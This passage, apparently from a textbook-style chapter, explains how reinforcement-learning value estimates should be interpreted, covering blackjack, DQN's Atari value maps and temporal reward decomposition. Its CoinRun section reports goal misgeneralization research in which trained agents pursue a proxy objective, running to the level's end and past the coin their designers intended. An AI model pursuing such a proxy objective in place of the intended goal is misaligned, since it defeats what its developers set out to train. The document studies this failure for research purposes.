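A state consists of the player's total, the dealer's face-up card, and whether the player has a usable ace, meaning one that can count as 11 without the player going bust. The player should always hit below 12, so only totals from 12 to 21 need a decision. Sutton and Barto evaluate a player who sticks only on 20 or 21 by simulating 500,000 games and averaging the results that followed each state. The resulting values are mostly low but rise steeply at 20 and 21.

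The ridge follows from the card odds. *Evaluating Model-Free Policy Optimization in Masked-Action Environments via an Exact Blackjack Oracle* (Song, 2026) calculates the value of sticking as the probability that the dealer goes bust or finishes lower, minus the probability that the dealer finishes higher. In 500,000 simulations for *Probabilities in Blackjack* (Parthasarathy, 2023), the dealer went bust 28.5 percent of the time, finished on 17, 18 or 19 in 41.7 percent of hands, on 20 in 17.6 percent, and on 21 in 12.2 percent. A player who sticks on 20 therefore wins about 70 percent of the time and loses about 12 percent, for a value of 0.58.

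The table extends this calculation to other hands without a usable ace. It averages over the dealer's face-up cards and assumes that earlier cards don't affect the odds of later ones.

| Player's total | Value if the player sticks only on 20 or 21 | Value of sticking now |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | −0.55 | −0.43 |
| 15 | −0.64 | −0.43 |
| 17 | −0.69 | −0.29 |
| 18 | −0.71 | 0.00 |
| 19 | −0.73 | 0.27 |
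| 20 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 21 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Much of the drop in value from 20 to 19 comes from the player's policy. This player draws another card on 19 and goes bust on anything except an ace or a 2. Sticking would raise the value of 19 by 1.00 and shrink the gap between the two hands to 0.31.

The values of 20 and 21 would stay the same under the best policy, which also sticks on them. They do depend on the player sticking, since hitting on 20 has a value of −0.86. But the player is often dealt such a hand before making any choice. According to Parthasarathy, the first two cards from a single deck add up to 20 about 10.3 percent of the time and to 21 about 4.8 percent.

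Other features of Sutton and Barto's map depend on the deal. Values drop when the dealer shows an ace, and low totals are worth more with a usable ace, because the ace can switch from 11 to 1 if the next card is high. Someone could misread these differences as the player's preferences about who holds the aces. A player who maximized expected reward would swap a 19 for a 20, but the game never offers that swap.

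### Splitting a return into skill and luck

A formula from Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, separates what an agent's actions contributed to a result from what chance contributed:

G = V(s₀) + Σₜ γᵗ [ A(sₜ,aₜ) + γ B(sₜ,aₜ,sₜ₊₁) ]

G is the return from one particular episode, and V(s₀) is the average return from its starting state. The advantage, A, measures the effect of the agent's actions. The luck term, B, measures how much better the next state turned out than the average next state after that action:

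B(s,a,s′) = V(s′) − E[ V(s′) | s,a ]

An earlier paper, *Direct Advantage Estimation* (Pan, Gürtler and colleagues, 2021), gives the reason for treating the advantage as an action's effect. It defines that effect by comparing what follows from the action with what would normally have happened, which here means the policy's average. In one example, an agent moves along a line of states, choosing "up" for 1 point or "down" for nothing at each one. Its choice doesn't affect where it goes next. Suppose it chooses at random and there is no discounting. The action value of "up" is 5.5 with ten choices left and 1.5 with two left, but its advantage is 0.5 both times. The action values differ because of later rewards, which the present choice doesn't affect.

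To define luck in the same way, Pan and Schölkopf imagine a second player called nature. The agent chooses an action, and nature then chooses the next state with the probabilities that the dynamics specify. In blackjack, nature moves after the player asks for a card and before it is turned over. For nature, moving to s′ has an action value of V(s′), and the average over its possible moves is E[V(s′) | s,a]. Subtracting that average from V(s′) gives nature's advantage, which is the luck term. Nature has no goal, since its policy is just the card odds. Game theorists likewise describe a random event as a "move by nature".

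The formula works because the two terms for a single step add up to a familiar quantity:

A(s,a) + γ B(s,a,s′) = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The right-hand side is the error that an actor-critic program computes after each step. If we add up these errors over an episode with the appropriate discounting, each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, which leaves only the return minus V(s₀).

The error from a single step therefore mixes skill with luck. An actor-critic program may make an action more likely just because a good card followed it. Over many repetitions these mistakes tend to cancel out, because the luck term averages to zero for every state and action.

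In a made-up case where skill plays no part, an agent is in a state with a value of 5 and has two actions, and γ is 1. Each action gives no immediate reward and leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0. Both actions therefore have a value of 5 and an advantage of zero. If the agent reaches the state worth 10, B is +5. A value trace would show the estimate doubling right after the agent acted, even though the other action would have been just as good.

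We can do the same accounting for whole hands of blackjack with the values in the table above. Pan and Schölkopf's formula uses the expected reward for each action, so we have to treat the dealer's final total as a change of state, after which the reward is certain.

| Hand | Starting value | Effect of actions | Luck | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player starts on 12, hits, draws an 8 and sticks; dealer goes bust | −0.55 | 0 | +1.13 for the 8, +0.42 for the dealer going bust | +1 |
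| Player starts on 19 and sticks, against the usual policy; dealer finishes on 20 | −0.73 | +1.00 | −1.27 | −1 |

The winning player followed the usual policy, and the 8 accounts for the whole rise in value from −0.55 to 0.58. The losing player made a much better decision than usual and then had bad luck.

### What the split counts as luck

The word "skill" can mislead here, because the advantage compares an action only with the agent's own usual behavior. An agent that always takes the same action in a given state has an advantage of zero for every action it takes, even if it plays perfectly. An expert's ability raises the state values, including V(s₀).

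V(s₀) can also contain luck. If an episode starts after the deal, a player dealt a 20 has a high starting value, and the formula's luck term leaves out the deal. If the episode starts before the deal, the luck term includes it. Under the casino rules that Song analyzes, which include options such as doubling the bet, a hand has an expected value of −0.0016 bets before the deal, assuming optimal play. Being dealt a 20 raises that to roughly 0.6, and the luck term includes the entire increase.

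In a deterministic environment, each action can lead to only one next state. That state is the average next state, so B is always zero. When the cliff-walking agent steps off the edge by accident, the formula assigns the whole loss to the agent's action, although many people would call it bad luck. The same is true when a language model happens to pick a bad word. The formula separates the effects of the agent's actions from those of its environment, whether the actions were deliberate or accidental.

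In Pan and Schölkopf's lottery example, two people choose their favorite numbers and one wins a million dollars. Unlike a good blackjack hand, the win resulted from the player's choice, but every set of numbers had the same expected value beforehand, so the choice has an advantage of zero.

Calculating the luck term requires knowing what else could have happened, which a value trace doesn't record. Pan and Schölkopf therefore trained a separate network to model the possible next states. On MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, they compared training methods that accounted for both the advantage and luck terms, only the advantage, or neither. Including the luck term made little difference in the deterministic games. In the games with random events, the method that included both terms did best and the one that included neither did worst. A jump in a value trace from one of these games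 could be due to the agent's action, chance or both, and the trace alone can't show which.

Luck also makes blackjack hard to learn. Song compared three training methods, one of which subtracts the average return for each situation, much as an actor-critic program subtracts V(s). After a million hands, the player trained this way was losing 0.047 bets per hand, while the players trained with the other two methods were losing 0.33 and 0.42 after more training. Song gives the subtraction much of the credit, but the other methods also search for a policy differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. The best player chose the optimal action in only 46 percent of the 4,600 situations.

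### One value can fit different futures

The luck term helps explain how a value became high, but not which outcome will follow. Sticking on 18 has a value of about zero because the player wins 43 percent of the time, loses 43 percent and draws the rest, but a guaranteed draw would also have a value of zero.

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, prove that this kind of ambiguity can remain even when someone knows every action value. Their proof uses a small branching environment with more than one optimal policy. For a simpler example, suppose a corridor ends in a fork, and the left and right branches each lead to 1 point. With no discounting, entering the corridor has a value of 1, and so does each branch. An agent that always goes left would have the same table of action values as one that always goes right, so nobody could tell from the table which branch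 either agent will visit.

Yau and colleagues' solution is to record the missing information during training. Alongside Q, the program learns a "belief map", H. For each state and action, H holds the expected number of future visits to every state-action pair, with later visits discounted. (Other methods split a value by when the reward is due.) The update for H has the same form as the one for Q-learning:

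H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α [ 1(s,a) + γ H(s′,a*) − H(s,a) ]

Here 1(s,a) is a map with a one for the current state-action pair and zeros elsewhere, and a* is the highest-value action in the next state. Each agent's belief map will have a one for the branch that agent takes, left or right.

The two tables have to agree with each other. Multiplying each expected visit by the reward for that state-action pair, and adding up the results, must give the action value:

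Q(s,a) = Σ H(s,a)[x,u] · R(x,u), summed over all state-action pairs (x,u)

This equation holds throughout training if both tables start at zero and learn from the same experience at the same rate. Yau and colleagues have no such guarantee for deep networks, which only approximate the two tables.

A blackjack example illustrates what a belief map can reveal. The dealer shows a 5, the player holds 7, and the agent has learned from a small, fixed set of recorded games. The agent sticks because it expects to go bust if it hits. This is a mistake, since no single card can take a 7 past 21. Sticking on 7 wins only if the dealer goes bust, so one more card could only help. The action values would show that the agent rates sticking above hitting, but not the faulty prediction behind that rating.

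The example also helps answer an objection in the reviews that NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, published with *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020). One reviewer asked why anyone would need a belief map when they could run the agent and see where it goes. Running this agent in the real game would show what happens after a hit, whereas the belief map shows what the agent's training led it to predict. The reviewer accepted that the two can differ but considered the example engineered and wanted evidence from realistic settings. The meta-review made the same request.

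The reviewer also pointed out that the theorem rests on a single counterexample. It proves only that action values don't always determine the expected future. The ambiguity in the proof comes from ties between optimal policies. If there is only one optimal policy, someone who knows its action values and the dynamics can follow the highest-valued actions and calculate where they lead. Knowing the agent's policy also resolves a tie. P-learning, the method for recovering dynamics from values, takes the policy as an input, so the theorem doesn't conflict with it.

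Yau and colleagues say their maps show the outcome an agent is trying to achieve. Another reviewer asked how anyone could check this, and suggested building an agent whose intention is known in advance or using the maps to change an agent's behavior. The mathematics supports only the weaker claim that a belief map shows what the agent is predicted to encounter. The player who sticks only on 20 or 21 will hit on 19 and go bust 11 times out of 13. An accurate belief map would therefore put most of its weight on going bust, even though the player isn't trying to go bust.

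## Atari: what high-value screens in Space Invaders and Seaquest show

The blackjack values fit in a small table, but a program that plays video games has to estimate its values from the screen images. Some of the best-known value maps come from the deep Q-network (DQN), which researchers at Google DeepMind trained to play Atari 2600 games. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues reported its results on 49 games in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015).

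DQN is now a historical system. *CR-Eyes* (2026) lists its score in the submarine game Seaquest as 5,286, compared with 356,584 for a later program, Dreamer. DQN's value maps are still worth studying because their creators explained why particular screens received high or low values.

### From pixels to a value

DQN's input is the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 grayscale pixels. Three layers of the network pick out visual patterns, a fourth combines them in 512 units, and the output layer estimates Q for each available action. Q is the expected return from taking that action and playing as well as possible afterward. The network learns these estimates with the Q-learning rule from the cliff-walking example, except that each update adjusts the whole network instead of one table entry.

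DQN usually takes the action with the highest Q. If it always did, the value of a state would equal that Q, so researchers use it as V. In the tests, 5 percent of DQN's moves were random, and V doesn't account for them.

V is roughly a count of the scoring events expected soon, because of two details of the training. Any gain in score counted as 1 point and any loss as −1, whatever its size. The discount factor was 0.99 per decision, and the agent made about 15 decisions per second, so a reward 4.6 seconds away counts half as much as an immediate one. If points came at a steady rate, about 78 percent of a screen's value would come from the next ten seconds.

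### The Space Invaders map

In Space Invaders, the player shoots at rows of enemy ships that move down the screen. Mnih and colleagues let DQN play for two hours and recorded the activity of the 512 units at each screen. They plotted this record using a method called t-SNE, with dots colored from dark blue for the lowest V to dark red for the highest.

Full and nearly cleared screens had high values, while half-cleared screens had lower ones. According to Mnih and colleagues, the network has learned that clearing a screen brings a new one full of ships, whereas a half-cleared screen offers less immediate reward.

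A made-up version of the game shows how this pattern can arise. A full screen has 12 ships. Each hit takes 5 steps while more than eight ships are left, 10 while five to eight are left, and 15 after that. Each hit earns 1 point, and hitting the last ship immediately brings a new full screen. The discount factor is 0.99.

| Ships left | 12 (full) | 8 | 4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to the next hit | 5 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
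| Value | 10.9 | 9.0 | 8.7 | 10.2 |

The values fall and then rise again, as they do on DQN's map. But this version involves no choices, because the ships disappear on a fixed schedule.

DQN's behavior in Space Invaders fits an agent that wants to hit ships, for which a full screen is a good place to be. Reading the map as a list of likes would suggest that DQN likes full screens, but it starts with one and spends the game emptying it. An agent that wanted full screens would also have to shoot eventually, because the ships keep descending and clearing the screen is the only way to get another full one. But it would have a reason to hold its fire for as long as it safely could, and DQN shoots ships throughout.

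The map also groups some screens that look quite different. Near the end of a level, the orange bunkers that shelter the player no longer matter much, so screens with and without them appear close together and have similar values. When Mnih and colleagues added screens from 30 minutes of human play, the map had a similar structure. The network evidently processes a screen in much the same way whether DQN or a person was playing.

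### Thirty frames of Seaquest

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies, rescues divers and has to surface for oxygen. An earlier paper on DQN, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), plots the predicted value over 30 frames of this game. The value jumps when an enemy appears on the left, peaks when the agent's torpedo is about to hit it, and falls back to about where it started once the enemy is gone.

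The jump in value shows only that the network predicts more reward with this enemy on the screen than without it, not that the agent is pleased the enemy is there. The same jump would occur if the agent wanted to destroy enemies, wanted points, or had simply learned to fire whenever a certain shape appeared.

The value peaks when the torpedo is already on its way and the reward is close and nearly certain. An accurate prediction would have risen just as much if the agent had fired by accident, so the peak is poor evidence that the agent wants the torpedo to hit, even if it does. The agent's earlier decision to fire is better evidence.

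The value falls at the end because V includes only future rewards, and the agent has just collected this one. With a reward of 1 and a discount of 0.99, if the value after the hit is 5, the value just before it should be 1 + 0.99 × 5, or 5.95. An accurate critic would show this drop of 0.95 when everything goes according to plan, so the drop isn't a sign of disappointment or of regret that the enemy is gone.

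Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) found the same connection between enemies and value in a larger study of Seaquest, *Graying the black box*. They recorded 120,000 screens from a DQN agent and compared the values with features such as the oxygen level and the number of enemies. Values were high when oxygen was plentiful and many enemies were present. Enemies can kill the submarine, so reading high values as preferences would imply that the agent enjoys danger.

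In Seaquest, being close to refueling didn't raise the value, although the agent had learned to refuel. After picking up a diver, it would keep shooting until its oxygen was critically low, then surface for air. A value map would not show that the agent regularly goes to the surface.

Divers didn't raise the value either. The game awards points for them only when the player surfaces with six, and this agent never collected more than two. It sometimes shot at them as if they were enemies. Divers might well have raised the value for a better player, who could have turned them into points.

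### Breakout and Pong

The agent's behavior and its values agree better in Breakout, where the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so the ball bounces around above the bricks. In a trace from Mnih and colleagues, the value is about 17 while the agent clears the lowest bricks, about 21 when it is about to break through, and above 23 once it has.

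Here the agent does work toward the high-value situation. Zahavy and colleagues found that once their agent started a tunnel, it kept going until it finished, which is evidence of a prospect preference for having a tunnel. The high value itself has a simpler explanation. A ball above the wall destroys many bricks without any help from the paddle. Sometimes the agent got the ball there early by luck, when a bug in the emulator (the software that runs the game) let it through an unfinished tunnel. The network gave those screens high values too.

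For Pong, a simple version of table tennis, Mnih and colleagues plotted the value of each action. While the ball is moving toward the agent's paddle, every action has a value of about 0.7. A little later, the agent has to move up to reach the ball. "Up" keeps its high value, but "down" drops to −0.9 because it would lose the point. After the agent returns the ball, the values rise until the ball reaches the opponent's edge of the screen, when every action has a value of about 1.

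The gap in value between "up" and "down" helps predict what the agent will do, because the agent chooses between those actions at a given moment. The rise from 0.7 to 1 is a difference between two moments, which the agent never chooses between. The highest values in the trace occur when the agent has practically won the point and no action makes any difference.

The network's predictions may also depend on unexpected features of the screen. In Pong, the opponent follows a fixed rule based on the ball's position, so an agent could rely partly on the opponent's paddle. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports that agents consistently rely on such shortcuts and fail on simplified versions of their games. A high value could therefore depend on something that merely tends to accompany a good position.

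### The missing size of rewards

DQN was trained on clipped rewards, which counted every gain as 1 point, so its values don't reflect how large the gains were. At the start of Seaquest, an enemy is worth 20 points and a rescued diver 50. These can rise to 90 and 1,000 later in the game, but all of them counted the same in training. Mnih and colleagues acknowledge that this could affect performance, since the agent can't tell a large reward from a small one.

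In Pac-Man, an ordinary brick was worth 1 point and an occasional bonus box 100, yet Zahavy and colleagues found that screens with the box visible had lower values. They attribute this to clipping, which explains why the box added no more than a brick would but doesn't fully explain why the values were lower. The number of bricks left may also have had something to do with it. Either way, we couldn't conclude that the agent disliked the box, or even that it would have passed up 100 points if its training had counted them.

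*ReShap* (2026), which explains the decisions of Atari agents newer than DQN, also reduces every reward to −1, 0 or 1 to keep training stable.

### Separating the situation from the choice

Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, redesigned DQN to estimate state values and advantages separately. Their network has shared layers for processing the screen, followed by two branches. One branch outputs a single number, V, and the other outputs an advantage for each action. The network then combines them:

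Q(s,a) = V(s) + [ A(s,a) − average of A(s,·) over all actions ]

Without the subtraction, the network could add 100 to V and take 100 from every A without changing Q, so training on Q alone would not determine V. The subtraction makes the V branch equal the plain average of the action values. The V on DQN's maps is slightly different because it is the largest action value.

To find out what each branch responds to in Enduro, a driving game in which the player must pass other cars, Wang and colleagues calculated how much a small change in each pixel would alter that branch's output. The result is a saliency map, which highlights the most influential parts of the screen.

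The value branch responded to the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear, and to the score display. The advantage branch hardly responded to anything when the road ahead was clear, but it responded to a car directly in front. Traffic on the horizon affects how well the next stretch is likely to go, but steering matters only when a collision is possible.

Score digits show how far a game has progressed, which can help predict what comes next. They can therefore influence an agent's estimates even if the agent doesn't care about its score, though people could easily conclude that it does. Zahavy and colleagues found that the digits influenced DQN's estimates in several games, and they treated this as a possible flaw. In Breakout, only the score distinguishes the second wall of bricks from the first, so a network that depends on the digits may fail to apply what it learned on the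 first wall.

*Action Q-Transformer* (2023) shows a similar split in Seaquest. The part of its network that estimated state value focused on the fish, which earn points when shot, and on the oxygen gauge when oxygen ran out. The part that estimated advantages focused on a fish at the upper left for the action "up and right" and on one at the lower left for "down and right". The oxygen level matters whatever the agent does next, whereas the position of a fish helps determine which move is best.

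The two parts of Q can also differ greatly in size. For an agent trained on Seaquest with an improved version of DQN, Wang and colleagues report an average state value of about 15 and an average gap of about 0.04 between the best and second-best actions, which is less than 0.3 percent of the state value. Nearly all of the color in a value map of this game would reflect the quality of the situation, and the differences that decide the agent's next move would be too small to see.

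Some newer critics estimate only the difference in value between two screens. *Relative Value Learning* (2026), for example, trains an Atari critic on pairs of screens. An output of +3 means that more reward is likely to follow from one screen than from the other. It doesn't mean that the agent prefers that screen, although a difference in value is easier to mistake for a preference than a single value is.

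### Splitting a value by time

Belief maps break a value down by the states and actions that lie ahead. Another option is to break it down by time. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, developed a method for doing this, called temporal reward decomposition. Their network outputs a list in place of each Q:

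[ E(Rₜ), γE(Rₜ₊₁), γ²E(Rₜ₊₂), …, everything after that ]

Each entry is the discounted reward that the network predicts for one future step, except the last, which combines all later steps. Adding up the entries gives Q, but you can't recover the list from Q, since many lists have the same sum.

In the introductory example, a drone can take one of two routes. The upper route leads to a treasure chest worth 4 points on the fifth step, and the lower route passes four coins worth 1 point each. The discount factor is 0.95.

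| Route | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up, to the chest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down, past the coins | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

A drone that maximized its expected return would go down because, as the lists show, the coins arrive sooner. Both routes yield 4 points before discounting, so the drone has a prospect preference for the lower route without any outcome preference for coins. The two Q values alone would not rule out a preference for coins over treasure, or a chest that was worth less. If the chest were worth 4.4 points, the drone would go up.

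To train the network, Towers and colleagues compare the first entry with the reward the agent receives, and each later entry with the discounted entry one place earlier in the next state's list, because a reward due in ten steps will be due in nine after the agent takes one step. Training only the sum didn't work because it didn't constrain where in the list the network placed each reward.

They didn't have to train their Atari agents from scratch. They took existing DQN agents and trained new networks to imitate them while also learning the lists. With 25 steps listed separately, the new agents scored about as well as the old ones:

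| Game | Original DQN agent | Retrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

These scores come from one training run per game, so the small gains may be due to chance. The new networks' overall Q values were also close to the originals'. But the lists describe the retrained agent, and the original might have expected the same total at different times.

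Over the 40 steps listed, the Space Invaders agent predicted a reward every 8 or 9 steps, and the Breakout agent every 15. Because clipping limits each reward to 0 or 1, its expected size equals its probability. In one Space Invaders screen, the network assigned high probability to hits 6 and 15 steps ahead, but spread its predictions for the third and fourth hits over several steps. Lists like these could help check the explanation for DQN's Space Invaders map. If that explanation is right, a full screen should have many predicted hits soon, and a nearly cleared screen should have more of its predicted hits later.

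However, 40 steps may be too few to show the whole pattern. At a discount factor of 0.99, a steady stream of rewards would have a third of its value in the first 40 steps. The other two-thirds would be in the final entry, which doesn't separate rewards by when they arrive.

Towers and colleagues also used saliency maps to find which parts of a Breakout screen influenced particular reward predictions. The ball had the most influence on the prediction for the next step, and the bricks mattered more for the prediction 40 steps ahead.

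Towers and colleagues compared the reward lists for firing and for doing nothing in Seaquest. The list for firing showed an earlier reward, and after the later reward in the other list, the two were nearly identical. They infer that an agent that doesn't fire now will probably fire a moment later. This may help explain why the differences in value between actions in Seaquest are so small. Delaying an immediate point by four steps would reduce its discounted value by 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 0.04.

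### Knowing when a reward will come, but not why

A list of expected rewards gives their timing and size but not the agent's goal. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, rewarding one for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and ghosts, a third for staying alive, and the fourth for losing a life quickly. They then asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from lists of expected rewards and from other explanations of its decisions.

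| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Summary of expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map for the next action | 22.5% |
| Guessing | 25% |

The reward summaries did better than chance mainly because of one agent. Participants identified the agent trained to lose a life 50.5 percent of the time, and it was the only one with negative rewards. For the other three goals, their answers were close to chance. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the summaries, which were the most technical of the four explanations, and some participants said they were confused. Someone who knew the reward rules might have recognized the survival agent from its steady half-point per step. But the agents trained to eat dots and to eat pills and ghosts both received 1 point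 at a time, so no one could tell from the rewards what the agent ate. The videos, which showed what an agent did, were more informative than the reward forecasts.

Later methods add some of this missing information. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits predictions by time and by type of reward or event, and *TalkToAgent* (2025) splits Q values by time and by the separate objectives that make up the reward. In Ms. Pac-Man, such a method might predict that the agent will eat a ghost in about 20 steps. That prediction would fit an agent that is hunting the ghost or one that is heading for some dots with the ghost in its way.

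## CoinRun: the critic scores the wall highest and the agent walks through it

The Atari studies observed agents in the games they had trained on, where many different goals would lead to the same play. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues changed the game after training. This let them check separately what the critic's estimate responded to and where the agent went, and the two did not match.

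### The game and the training

CoinRun is a platform game. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles such as buzzsaws to reach a coin. Collecting the coin ends the episode and earns 10 points, the only reward in the game. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorizing a few routes. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

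Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used actor-critic algorithm. PPO limits how far the actor shifts in each round of updates, and here the actor gained nothing extra from changing an action's probability by more than 20 percent. The actor and critic were small networks on top of a larger shared network, which processed one image at a time and had no memory. Training lasted 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, with a discount factor of 0.999.

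When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. Two other groups found the same behavior. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, used a different training algorithm and a network with memory. Over ten training runs, their agents earned almost the same average reward when the coin was invisible, which suggests that they only collected it by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the original training and found that the agent got the coin in 59.1 percent of levels, only slightly more than the 55.5 percent for a simple program that just ran and jumped to the right. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was in view behind the agent. The coin was within reach, because another agent, which Armstrong and colleagues had retrained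 to seek coins, went back and took it.

A little variety in the coin's position during training largely prevents this. Langosco and colleagues got much better results after placing the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels. Shah and colleagues varied its position only within the last fifth of each level, and their agents then went for coins wherever they were.

### What raises the critic's estimate

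These results concern the actor. To test the critic, Langosco and colleagues collected 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a visible coin and some without, and compared its average value estimates. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

Langosco and colleagues also made saliency maps of the critic's output, like the ones for Enduro. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, but they are limited evidence because the sign of a pixel's influence was hard to interpret. For example, buzzsaws, which kill the agent, sometimes appeared to raise the estimate. The researchers therefore relied only on the size of the influence, and they accept that the coin might still matter somewhat.

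Images from the end of a level differ from earlier ones in more than the wall, so the averages alone can't show that the wall raises the critic's estimate. The saliency maps make this likely but don't prove it.

The network in *Understanding RL Vision* seems to have behaved differently, since its estimate rose briefly when it mistook a background shape for a coin. But that was a separate network playing ordinary levels, where a coin always meant the end was near. A critic that learned to estimate the chance of finishing could base its estimate on the coin, the wall, or both.

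### The wall the agent walks through

The agent's behavior so far fits at least two goals. It might be heading for the wall, where the critic's estimate is highest, or just moving right. An ordinary level doesn't show which, because the wall stops the agent either way.

Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall. But the agent walked through the wall all 114 times it got there. If it had stopped or turned back even 3 percent of the time, the chance of 114 passes in a row would have been only about 3 percent.

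This rules out the wall as the agent's destination, because an agent trying to be at the wall would have stayed there or come back after passing through it. It also rules out the idea that the agent acts by seeking the highest critic value within reach, since it walked away from the highest value in the episode. Anyone who took the brightest spot on a value map of the level to be the agent's goal would have been wrong.

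The experiment doesn't establish that the agent wants to go right. It could have a goal that lies further right, or no goal beyond a habit of pressing one button while dodging obstacles. (The same paper proposes a formal test for goal-directed behavior, but applies it to a gridworld and not to this agent.)

The disagreement is less strange given that the critic influenced the actor only during training. The training levels had no space beyond the wall and episodes ended at the coin, so no update taught the actor what to do past that point. If the agent had trained in levels with permeable walls, stepping past the wall would have taken it from a high value estimate to a lower one, and the resulting negative error would have made that step less likely.

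Neither the actor nor the critic had ever seen the far side of an end wall, so one could object that it is unfair to expect sensible outputs from either. The critic's low estimates beyond the wall may mean very little. But the agent moved consistently there, and the high estimate just before the wall came from a position much like those the critic had seen in training. The objection also supports the main point, because if the critic's estimates expressed what the agent wanted, they should have kept matching its behavior in new places, and they didn't.

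### A goal of its own, or a forecast?

Langosco and colleagues conclude that the critic learned a proxy objective, a stand-in for the intended goal that worked equally well in training. In their account, the designers wanted the agent to reach the coin, but the critic came to value reaching the wall, and the actor, which learned from the critic, came to move right. They call the result a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

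The other reading is that the critic only predicts reward. In every training level, an agent that reached the wall collected 10 points at about the same moment, so a high estimate there was correct. The coin was always there when the wall was, so the network could ignore it and still predict well. When the researchers removed or moved the coin, the prediction became wrong, but wrongly predicting reward at the wall is different from aiming to get there.

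Both readings fit the 950 images, the saliency maps and the permeable wall. To tell them apart, we would need to change what the critic ought to predict without changing the wall. There are two fairly simple ways to do this, and Langosco and colleagues tried neither.

- Freeze the actor, so that the agent keeps running right, and go on training the critic in levels with randomly placed coins. If the critic is a forecaster, its estimate at the wall should fall when the agent has already passed the coin, and rise wherever the agent is about to run into one.
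- Keep the original levels, but replace the actor with one that always stops two steps short of the wall, and go on training the critic. A forecaster's estimate for that spot should drop to zero, even though the wall and the coin are where they always were. If the critic's output expressed an aim of reaching the wall, a change of actor would be no reason for it to drop.

The critic would very likely pass both tests, because its training only moves its estimates toward the rewards that follow. It is therefore better to read its values as forecasts by default. This reading also assumes less, because a critic takes no actions and so cannot pursue an objective.

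A quicker method is to edit single features of a recorded image and check how the critic's value changes, as Naderi and colleagues did in Crafter. One could paste an end wall into the middle of a level, or put a buzzsaw between the agent and the wall. This would show which features the critic relies on, and whether it responds only to walls or also to danger. It couldn't fully separate the two readings, though, because a critic that predicted "the agent will reach the wall" would respond to the buzzsaw in the same way as one that predicted "the agent will get 10 points."

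The first reading would still be right about an agent that chose its moves by comparing this critic's estimates. That agent would probably stop at the permeable wall, just as an agent that followed the random walker's map would head for the exits. An actor that learned from these estimates in the new levels would probably stop there too. "Proxy objective" is a fair name for what such an agent would learn from the critic, but it doesn't describe the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained, which walked through the wall.

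Later work on this kind of failure has measured proxy goals by behavior. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a mouse in a maze that learns to go to a corner, or to a dish, where it used to find cheese. To check for the proxy goal, the researchers scored the mouse with a second reward function, not used in training, that gave one point for reaching the corner or the dish. The scores suggested that mice that missed the cheese could still reach the corner or dish. This method doesn't use the critic's estimates.

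### How much of the level is left

The forecasting reading also suggests why the critic scores the wall so highly. The agent sees only part of a level at a time, and the wall is a reliable sign that the level is nearly over. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) shows how much a value estimate depends on information about how close the level is to ending. The paper uses Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels that includes CoinRun.

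Their main example comes from Ninja, another game in which the agent earns 10 points for reaching a goal on the right. Two levels open with the same arrangement of platform and bombs, and in both the best move is to go right. But a trained agent finishes one in 24 steps and the other in 50. With a discount factor of 0.999, the values of the two opening screens are

10 × 0.999²⁴ ≈ 9.76 and 10 × 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 9.51

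so the shorter level starts with the higher value, although the agent has no reason to act differently. If the agent always succeeds, its value simply rises by about 0.01 with every step, in a nearly straight line, until it reaches the goal.

The opening screen doesn't show how long the level is, so a critic can predict the right value only by recognizing the level, for instance by its background. One of the two Ninja levels has a black background and the other a blue one, and a network could learn that black means a higher value. A value map would then make it look as if the agent liked black backgrounds.

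Raileanu and Fergus found signs of this in agents trained with PPO on 200 levels. Their value estimates rose almost linearly through an episode in both CoinRun and Ninja, as if they depended on the number of steps remaining. The estimates of an agent trained on 10,000 levels, too many to recognize individually, didn't show that trend. That agent played new levels better, but its value predictions were less accurate.

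The same pattern appeared in most of the 16 games for agents trained on between 200 and 10,000 levels. Agents trained on more levels did better on new ones, but their critics had larger errors. This shows that an agent can get better at a game while its value estimates get worse. It doesn't mean that bad predictions cause good play, because the number of levels affects both.

### Giving the actor and the critic separate networks

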